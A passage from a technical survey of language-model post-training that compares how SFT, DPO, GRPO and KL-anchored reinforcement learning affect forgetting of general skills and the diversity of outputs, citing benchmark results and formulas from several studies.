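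Useful transfer can require much more divergence. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, unsafe answers to BeaverTails requests fell from 58.1% under the SFT model to 17.9% after PPO. By the same formula, that improvement requires an average divergence of at least 0.34 nats per response, about 80 times the minimum for the loss on APPS. A divergence limit strict enough to rule out the loss on APPS would also have prevented most of the safety improvement.

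KL divergence measures how much a model's probabilities change, regardless of how the change affects its answers. Measuring it on prompts from other domains and tasks is still useful, because it needs no labels and can show where the model has changed most. But the developer has to test the answers to find out whether a change is harmful, since a single wrong character can break a program and a complete rewording may leave an answer just as good.

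## Loss of general knowledge and skills

Post-training often lowers a model's scores on benchmarks unrelated to the target behaviour. Researchers call this the alignment tax. OpenAI reported it in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, even though the training included a KL penalty. Mixing further training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning reduced the drop in scores. Catastrophic forgetting is a broader term for any loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Recent research on forgetting mostly compares reinforcement learning with SFT, and much less often includes DPO.

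### Erased and unexpressed knowledge

A model's test score can fall because training has erased a fact or skill from the network, or because the model still has the knowledge but no longer expresses it in the test. For example, its answers may have become too short to work through a problem, or it may refuse to answer or use a format that the scoring program cannot read. A better prompt or a little retraining can bring back knowledge that the model still has, but the developer has to teach erased knowledge again.

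Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. After GRPO on the same puzzle, it was 42.0%. The SFT model had probably started to answer ordinary requests as if they were puzzles, since training on one kind of puzzle is unlikely to have erased everything it knew about other requests. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost abilities.

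The simplest check is to count refusals and unreadable answers, then score the remaining answers separately. In the model-organism study, models trained with plain DPO often gave no readable answer, so low accuracy in those runs was weak evidence of what the models knew. On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the options without having it write an answer, which removes most effects of format and length. For written answers, worked examples in the prompt can show the model what kind of answer is required.

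A stronger check is to retrain the model briefly on questions in the test's format but about other subjects. If its score on the original test recovers, the knowledge must have survived, because the retraining did not supply it. If the score stays low, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short.

Pari and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to a model before and after training and measured whether paragraphs with similar internal representations stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means no change, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and one trained with SFT scored 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well. SFT had therefore changed how the network processed unrelated text as well as the format of its answers. The network may still contain the same facts, however, so this result does not show that SFT erased them.

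### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

The same study provides the most thorough comparison of forgetting. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. SFT used solutions written by larger models for mathematics (DeepSeek R1) and chemistry (GPT-4o), and existing data for tool use. GRPO used the same prompts with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty.

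After each run, Pari and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Besides MMLU and TruthfulQA, these were HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), IFEval (following exact instructions) and HumanEval (programming).

They varied the learning rate, batch size and other settings, with 80 possible combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO. For each method, they plotted the best trade-off between accuracy on the new task and the average score on the six benchmarks. GRPO's benchmark scores stayed almost level as it learned the new task, while SFT's fell with every improvement. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a large drop in benchmark scores, while in chemistry and tool use the scores fell steeply only at high accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern in a model that controls a simulated robot arm.

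This is strong evidence that GRPO causes less forgetting than this form of SFT, because the comparison holds performance on the new task equal. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result, since SFT was run with more settings and so had more chances of a good trade-off. The comparison did not include DPO.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Pari and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. This required hundreds of training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so they used a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on only the digits, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

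In the digit task, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as "0" or "8". Many different policies could therefore reach perfect accuracy, just as a language model can express a correct answer in many ways. The researchers fitted a curve to the results for each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

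| Measure of change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (best of two measures) | 0.55 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting best, and runs of SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. But reverse KL did almost as well, so the experiment is weak evidence that the direction of the KL matters. The fit for forward KL was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, and Pari and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

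To test whether drift causes forgetting or only correlates with it, the researchers also changed the drift directly. They calculated the labels that would make the digit classifier perfectly accurate with the least possible KL divergence, then trained it on those labels with SFT. It forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. In this small experiment, forgetting depended on the policy that training produced rather than on the training method.

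A developer with access to the model from before and after training can estimate the KL divergence between the two versions using only prompts from the new task. This is useful because no one can test everything a language model could do before training.

### Why reinforcement learning may stay close to the original

Suppose the original classifier is given an image of a 4 and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to the label "4", 0.2 to "0", 0.1 to "8" and 0.2 to odd labels. The closest perfectly accurate policy drops the odd labels and scales up the even ones in proportion, to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Its reverse KL from the original is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A policy that always answers "0" is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" leads to this more distant policy.

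Pari and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the closest perfect policy even without a KL penalty. The proof covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, and treats training as a repeated pair of steps:

1. Remove the incorrect responses from the current policy's distribution and scale up the correct ones in proportion. Of all perfectly accurate distributions, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the current policy.
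2. Move the network as close as possible to that distribution.

Because each round starts from the current policy, the sequence converges to whichever perfect policy has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the original. The researchers call this tendency RL's Razor.

The proof assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of exactly 0 or 1, and a set of policies that forms an exponential family (a class of distributions with a simple mathematical structure). Neural networks do not generally satisfy the last condition. The proof also requires that the network can represent a perfect policy while giving every response a nonzero probability. These requirements conflict whenever incorrect responses exist, so the result can at most describe a limit that training approaches. The second step must also be exact, or its errors must add up to a finite total over the whole run.

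The theorem concerns reverse KL, but the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. This difference matters little if the policy can represent any distribution. In that case, for a given accuracy below 100%, both divergences are smallest when training multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all incorrect responses by another. A real network may not be able to do this, and the two divergences can then favour different policies.

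The theorem also covers only the prompts of the new task. It does not explain why a small change on those prompts should preserve abilities elsewhere, and Pari and colleagues say they have no explanation for this.

### The four-way test

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the result. It trains on the policy's own responses, and it uses incorrect responses as well as correct ones. To separate these factors, Pari and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task, including 1–0 Reinforce, which samples from the policy and trains only on correct responses, and SimPO, an offline preference method related to DPO.

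| Method | Who wrote the training responses | Uses incorrect responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The policy | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The policy | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

Training on incorrect responses made little difference to forgetting. Both methods that trained on the policy's own responses caused little forgetting and had a smaller KL divergence at the same accuracy, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

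It would be a mistake to conclude from this that KL-anchored reinforcement learning forgets less than DPO. The reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty, so they do not measure what an anchor contributes. SimPO also lacks DPO's reference model. Its loss for a pair in this test was

loss = −log σ( log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) − 1 )

If the original model's log-probability is 20 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, SimPO's weight on the pair stays near its maximum until the gap has nearly closed. It falls to 0.5 only after the difference has changed by 21. DPO measures change from the reference model, so its weight starts at 0.5 and, with β at 0.1, is about 0.11 after the same change. A model trained with DPO may therefore drift less on such pairs.

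SimPO's incorrect responses also came from another model. The four-way test does not cover DPO on pairs in which both responses are sampled from the policy. The result is a reason to suspect that offline DPO on other models' answers causes forgetting like SFT does, but it comes from one task and a loss other than DPO's.

### Rival explanations

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a model that reads images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on seven tasks in sequence. With SFT, its accuracy on the science questions it had learned earlier fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. Its score on MMMU, a general test with images, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. After reinforcement learning, the MMMU score was 54.2%. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high for SFT.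 However, when Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT in their own experiments, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

Lai and colleagues conclude that neither the KL penalty nor written reasoning is the main reason for the better retention. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they attribute it to selective updates. Reinforcement learning changes the model mostly on questions it can already answer at least some of the time, while SFT also forces it to imitate answers to questions beyond its ability. Critics describe the paper's explanation differently. Pari and colleagues describe it as learning from incorrect responses, and Chen and colleagues as the way GRPO computes advantages.

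To test the role of advantages, Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, which multiplies each update by the raw reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. The other tasks include two safety tests, so the average loss does not measure only lost knowledge.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
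|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

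Chen and colleagues conclude that advantages improve learning but are not needed for retention. This fits the MMLU and Countdown runs well. On IFEval, however, REINFORCE led to more forgetting and less learning than GRPO, so advantages may help retention on some tasks.

The REINFORCE test does not rule out selective updates, because REINFORCE also learns nothing from questions the model always gets wrong. The same paper's Self-SFT experiment shows that limiting training to questions the model can answer is not enough to prevent forgetting. In Self-SFT, the original model writes five responses to each question, and SFT uses only the correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.

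The Self-SFT result is also hard to reconcile with a simple reading of RL's Razor. Self-SFT trains on the original model's correct responses, which are samples from the distribution in the first step of the proof, the one closest to the original model with perfect accuracy. But the forward KL was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. Two passes over a few stored responses probably taught the model their particular wording instead of the whole distribution. GRPO samples new responses throughout training, and Chen and colleagues found that SFT also forgot much less when the current policy generated new responses before each pass.

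Their explanation is that reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL from the optimal policy, can move one part of a distribution without changing the rest. They illustrate this with a simulation in which the ideal distribution has two bell-shaped peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy had only one peak, minimising reverse KL lost slightly more of the old peak (0.70) than minimising forward KL, which corresponds to SFT (0.64). When the policy had two peaks, minimising forward KL lost 0.12 of the old one, while minimising reverse KL moved the new peak and left the old one almost intact. However, minimising reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was further away. The simulation shows how the mechanism could work, but a language model is far more complicated.

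### How much the explicit penalty adds

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05 and to zero. Forgetting was about the same in both settings, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. These results, along with those of Pari and colleagues and Lai and colleagues, suggest that a KL penalty contributes little to retention when the reward comes from a reliable check of the answer. None of these experiments used a learned reward model, with which the penalty would matter more.

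A KL penalty can greatly reduce forgetting in SFT, which drifts much further without one. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting after ordinary SFT with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Adding a KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting but somewhat slowed learning of the new task. With β at only 0.001, the model learned the new task slightly better than without a penalty and still forgot much less. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in data similar to the model's earlier training data, gave the best results.

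In the model-organism study, by contrast, adding a penalty to SFT did not improve retention. Merging the trained model with the original restored some accuracy in that study, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that this kind of merging did not reduce forgetting.

### Exceptions to the KL rule

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned MMLU, Self-SFT had a KL divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points, while SFT on another model's answers had a KL divergence of 9.2 and lost 11.9. KL divergence is an even less reliable guide to forgetting when comparing runs on different new tasks. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed no loss after learning Countdown with GRPO, despite a KL divergence of 70.6, but lost 34.6 points after learning MMLU with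 Self-SFT, with a KL divergence of only 39.3.

Results were also mixed when models learned new facts. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared ways to teach new information to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, a larger KL divergence per token went with greater losses on IFEval and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. On a biomedical dataset, the correlation between KL divergence and losses on IFEval was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six trained models, so the results are inconclusive, but they suggest that the link between KL divergence and lost skills may not hold for every task.

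Damage inside the network may explain some of the forgetting that KL divergence does not predict. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions through either SFT or reinforcement learning, and measured how much training disrupted circuits, the groups of attention heads that the model relies on for a particular ability. SFT learned faster but disrupted more of the original circuits and caused more forgetting. The KL divergence between the models' outputs did not fully predict this forgetting.

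Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate how much drift leads to collapse. They trained five models to be safe with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a range of settings. As the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, safety and helpfulness scores fell. At about 0.3 per token, or about 60 over a 200-token response, the helpfulness score nearly collapsed in every model.

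A divergence above 0.3 per token is a good reason to suspect serious damage, but staying below that figure does not show that general knowledge is safe. The helpfulness scores came from a reward, not from tests of facts or skills, and both scores had already begun to fall at smaller divergences. Nemotron's losses on code, described in the previous section, also showed that serious harm can occur at a tiny divergence.

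The paper's remedy is to make a skill more robust when the developer first trains it. The method, FRPO, changes GRPO's objective from the average reward to

−λ · log( average of exp(−r/λ) )

where r is the reward and λ controls how much weight low rewards receive. Suppose λ is 0.5. A policy that always receives a reward of 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that receives 0 half the time and 1 half the time scores only 0.28, although the two have the same average. FRPO therefore favours policies that rarely do badly, which should lose less reward if later training changes them. After further training on code, a mathematics model trained with FRPO had 22% higher accuracy on MATH than one trained with GRPO.

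Researchers also disagree about whether larger models forget less. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that they do. Pari and colleagues found the same trade-off under SFT in 3B, 7B and 14B models. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay*, forgetting worsened with size, and the 14B model ended up below the 1.5B model's original level. Developers therefore cannot assume that a result from a small model will hold for a larger one, or that a larger model will forget less.

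### GRPO and evolution strategies

Evolution strategies can do reinforcement learning without gradients. They make many copies of a model, add random noise to the weights of each, and score the copies on a task. They then move the original weights in the direction of the noise in the copies that scored well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared this method with GRPO without a KL penalty, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each on four tasks in sequence. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but had different effects on other benchmarks.

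| After training on | MMLU, evolution strategies | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, evolution strategies | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Countdown | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Mathematics | 76.2% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Chemistry | 74.6% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

GRPO gained 0.8 points on MMLU but lost 1.3 on IFEval, while evolution strategies lost 3.7 points on MMLU and gained 2.2 on IFEval. The two benchmarks therefore rank the methods in opposite order, and a study that used only MMLU would have found no harm from GRPO.

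Hoy and colleagues explain the wider changes from evolution strategies as a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the task, so the rewards do not steer the noise there and it accumulates. The squared size of the total change should then be about

α² · d · T / N

where α is the learning rate (0.00075), d the number of weights (about 4 billion), T the number of updates and N the number of noisy copies (30). After the 100 updates on Countdown, the formula predicts a total change of 86.6, and the measured value was 87.3. After all 400 updates, the values were 173.2 and 173.0. GRPO's total change was only 1.8.

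The experiment also challenges the KL rule. During the chemistry stage, the KL divergence on chemistry questions was similar for the two methods, at 1.42 nats for evolution strategies and 1.31 for GRPO, but the MMLU score fell by 1.6 points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.5 under GRPO. The methods differed more in how far training on one task changed answers on others. Training on mathematics, for example, produced a divergence of 0.62 nats on chemistry questions with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. These values varied widely between three random seeds, and Hoy and colleagues measured reverse KL, so this is not an exact test of the rule that Pari and colleagues proposed.

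Models trained with evolution strategies still lost knowledge, even though they learned from responses written by slightly altered copies of the current model rather than by another model. This also complicates the case for on-policy data. How the method changes the weights seems to matter as well.

### When DPO restored skills and GRPO lowered them

The clearest exception to reinforcement learning's good record comes from *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026). Zeng and Huang tried to turn Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into a statistics specialist, using SFT with several data mixtures and then DPO or GRPO. They tested the models on GSM8K for mathematics, 287 multiple-choice questions from introductory statistics, and ARC for school science.

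| Training | GSM8K | Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 37.6% | 43.6% |
| SFT version 2 | 58.5% | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| SFT version 2, then DPO | 57.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% |
| SFT version 2, then GRPO (three runs) | 54.0–57.2% | 40.1–40.4% | 35.3–39.9% |
| SFT version 3.3 | 53.6% | 41.5% | 36.8% |
| SFT version 3.3, then DPO | 57.2% | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| SFT version 3.4 | 54.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
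| SFT version 3.4, then DPO | 59.0% | 41.5% | 41.8% |

SFT taught the model some statistics but weakened its mathematics and science. DPO then recovered part of the loss in versions 3.3 and 3.4 without lowering the statistics score. In version 3.4, it restored 4.4 of the 9.9 points lost on GSM8K. This took relatively little training, so some of the missing ability was probably still present but unexpressed. But the DPO data included about 2,400 mathematics pairs, which may have retaught the skill.

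DPO's limit on drift from the SFT model cannot explain the recovery, because staying close to that model would preserve the damage. The preference data are a more likely cause.

Only SFT version 2 received both DPO and GRPO. DPO lowered its GSM8K score by 0.7 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.4 to 4.6, even though GRPO's training data included GSM8K problems. One GRPO run also lowered the ARC score by 5 points. Zeng and Huang conclude that GRPO is too sensitive to its settings for this purpose. The comparison is limited because the two methods used different data, and GRPO slightly improved all three scores when it started from another SFT version. The differences on the statistics test are also tiny. DPO's gain on that test in version 2 was 0.35 points, which is one question.

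### Stage order in open pipelines

The same study shows how much DPO's effect depends on the training before it. When Zeng and Huang started from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not learned to follow instructions, applying DPO after SFT lowered GSM8K scores instead of raising them. Scores fell from 33.9% to 27.9% in one pipeline and from 36.5% to 27.0% in another that added a stage of instruction training. They suggest that these models could not make good use of the preference data.

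Published results from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two open training pipelines from the Allen Institute for AI, are hard to use for comparing DPO with reinforcement learning. Both pipelines apply SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and their developers publish benchmark scores for the stages. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a model that DPO has already changed. If a score falls after DPO and holds steady after reinforcement learning, this doesn't show that DPO does more damage, because DPO may have removed the most fragile skills first, leaving less for the later stage to lose.

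Reinforcement learning after DPO may also be wrongly credited with restoring skills that the model never lost. If DPO has made answers longer or changed their format, further training may reveal skills that the change had hidden. Any KL penalty in the last stage usually measures distance from the model after DPO, so it discourages changes to that model's faults as well as its skills. The stages also use different data. If the last stage rewards correct mathematics, a higher mathematics score is the intended result, not evidence of better retention.

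A fair comparison would train one model with DPO and another with reinforcement learning, from the same SFT checkpoint and on the same prompts, and test both when they perform equally well on the new task. Running DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, in both orders, would show how much the first stage changes the effect of the second.

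## Loss of output diversity

Post-training often makes a model's answers better but also more alike. This may do no harm when a question has one right answer, but it is a problem for a user who wants ten different story ideas, or for a programmer who samples a hundred solutions to find one that works, since the samples may all repeat the same mistake. DPO and KL-anchored reinforcement learning can both reduce diversity, partly because of the objective they share and partly because of the training data.

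### Measuring diversity

Diversity within a prompt is the variety among responses to the same prompt, and diversity across prompts is the variety among responses to different prompts. A model that answers every request for a cat joke with one joke, and every request for a tax joke with another, has no diversity within a prompt but some across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they took one response from each set and scored all 500 together.

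Scores for diversity of wording usually count distinct word sequences and correct for length. Scores for diversity of meaning use another network to turn each response into a vector, then subtract the average similarity between vectors from 1. The Vendi score converts such similarities into an effective number of different responses. For 16 responses, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if they are unrelated.

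Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). After the full post-training of the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B, the wording diversity score for its short stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the meaning diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model told more similar stories in more varied language. Neither score measures quality, and gibberish can score highly on both, so a diversity score means little without a quality score beside it.

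For tasks with checkable answers, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They sample n responses to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong. With 8 responses, 2 of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

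Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) can rise while the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k) falls. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves five of them on 80% of attempts and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, but its pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. A high pass@k does not require varied solutions, since a model that always solves a problem in the same way gets a perfect score on that problem.

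### A narrow optimum

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on one or a few kinds of response. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for this, so that even perfect training would produce it. Their argument starts from the formula for the optimum, which gives the odds between any two responses a and b:

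π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 under the reference model, and both receive a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the exponential term is 1, and the odds between the two answers stay at 9 to 1 for every value of β. Weakening the penalty moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, raising the probability of each correct answer by the same factor.

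Small differences in reward can produce very large differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first is about 7 times as likely as the second at the optimum when β is 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. When β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the first is more than 10^43 times as likely.

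When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely at the optimum. If an answer with a reference probability of 0.01 has a reward of 1.0, and one with a reference probability of 0.09 has a reward of 0.9, they are equally likely only when β is 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. A larger β favours the more common answer. When β is 0.01, the better answer is about 2,400 times as likely as the other.

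Equal rewards reduce diversity less than the word "collapse" suggests. With β at 0.1 and a reward of 0 for wrong answers, the two correct answers end at about 90% and 10%. The rarer one is ten times as common as before, so a user who samples 16 responses has an 81% chance of seeing it, up from 15%. The fixed odds between correct answers do serious harm when the reference model already makes one good answer thousands of times as likely as another, which can easily happen with long responses.

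Other researchers have described the KL penalty as a protection against collapse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, 2022) makes this case, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model could write. These results are compatible with the formula above. Without the penalty, always giving the single best-scoring response would be optimal, and the penalty rules that out. But the theorem still allows odds of 22,000 to 1 between two responses, and few users would ever see the less likely one.

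Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse KL from the policy to its target, which hardly penalises the policy for leaving out some of the target's common responses. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters only when the policy cannot match the target. A sufficiently flexible policy would reach the target with either direction, so a narrow target is the more basic problem. Both causes could contribute in a real training run, because a language model is flexible but training stops before it reaches the optimum.

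### The same argument applied to DPO

DPO has the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every response. The difference in reward then comes from the share of people, p, who prefer a to b, and the odds become

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

If people are evenly split between the two correct answers, the odds again stay at 9 to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first, then with β at 0.1 the odds become 58 to 1, and the answer that 40% of people prefer gets less than 2% of the probability. Only a β of 1 would preserve the 60 to 40 split. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) reports that Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed that KL-regularised preference learning can amplify dominant preferences in this way.

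The odds for a reinforcement learning run do not apply to a DPO run with the same β, because the developer chooses the reward scale in reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, while the preferences determine it in DPO. In DPO, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers means that 52.5% of people prefer the higher-reward one. With β at 0.1, this difference leads to odds of only 2.7 to 1 in favour of that answer.

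The argument also gives little indication of where a particular DPO run will end. The loss does not determine the probabilities of answers outside the preference pairs. With only one label per pair, the losing answer looks certainly worse, even if the two answers are equally good. Because one network learns from all the labels, those on similar prompts may partly cancel out, but DPO can still narrow the output more than the shared optimum would.

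### Narrowing during training

Reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity more than its objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both answers and 0 for anything else, using several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs reached nearly the full reward, but all but one ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually "1", which the original model already preferred. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep the same odds as before training, so these runs lost more diversity than the objective requires unless the original model almost never wrote "2".

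*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less diverse output to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only opposes. A common correct answer appears in more of the sampled responses, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. The effect can be calculated for two correct answers with initial probabilities of 9% and 1%, if each answer has its own parameter and training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the odds between them have widened from 9 to 1 to about 240 to 1, and the rarer answer's probability has fallen to 0.4%. A KL penalty would eventually restore the odds to 9 to 1, but a weak one would take a long time.

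The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Rare correct answers then receive larger rewards, and the policy moves towards giving each answer a probability proportional to its original reward. DPO on stored pairs does not have the feedback loop that this scaling counteracts, because the policy's current probabilities do not affect which responses it trains on. The loop can return if the developer repeatedly builds new pairs from the policy's own responses.

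### Measurements on the same model

Kirk and colleagues made the first careful measurements of diversity loss under reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a learned reward model and a KL penalty (β = 0.05). PPO produced better summaries than SFT, but its summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning. A third diversity measure, based on whether responses contradict one another, hardly changed. Diversity across prompts also fell, but by less. The reward model alone cannot explain this smaller loss, because using it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries left diversity across prompts about as high as under SFT, or higher.

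Raising the KL penalty coefficient β lowered both the quality of the summaries and their diversity within a prompt, so a stronger anchor does not reliably preserve variety. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because an extremely strong penalty would return the SFT model with its original diversity. The researchers found no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction following, perhaps because the diversity scores suit short outputs better.

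Few studies directly compare DPO with KL-anchored reinforcement learning. Janiak and colleagues applied DPO and KL-anchored PPO separately to the same SFT model and found almost equal output diversity on new instructions. Karouzos and colleagues covered more tasks, but studied a pipeline that applies reinforcement learning after DPO. They tested OLMo-3-7B checkpoints on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt. The reasoning version (Think) and the chat version (Instruct) both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Several other versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. None of the reinforcement learning used a KL penalty.

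| Version | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over the tasks. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had already lost most of its diversity in SFT. Think's SFT data came from two larger models, while Instruct's came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's DPO updates were small because its chosen and rejected responses were so alike.

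The table does not show that DPO narrows output more than reinforcement learning. DPO came before reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct pipelines, so it had more diversity to remove. RL-Zero kept far more diversity, but it also learned less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge rated RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's, but preferred those of Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. No version received DPO alone, and none matched the quality of Think or Instruct by a different method.

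Diversity also depended on the kind of reward. RL-Zero models kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions, but 88% when rewarded for writing code that passed tests.

To find out how much of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on exact instruction following and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On the short programming problems in HumanEval it was less than 10%, so nearly all of that loss came from removing wrong answers. The decline is harder to justify on questions about values, where Think lost 78% of its diversity.

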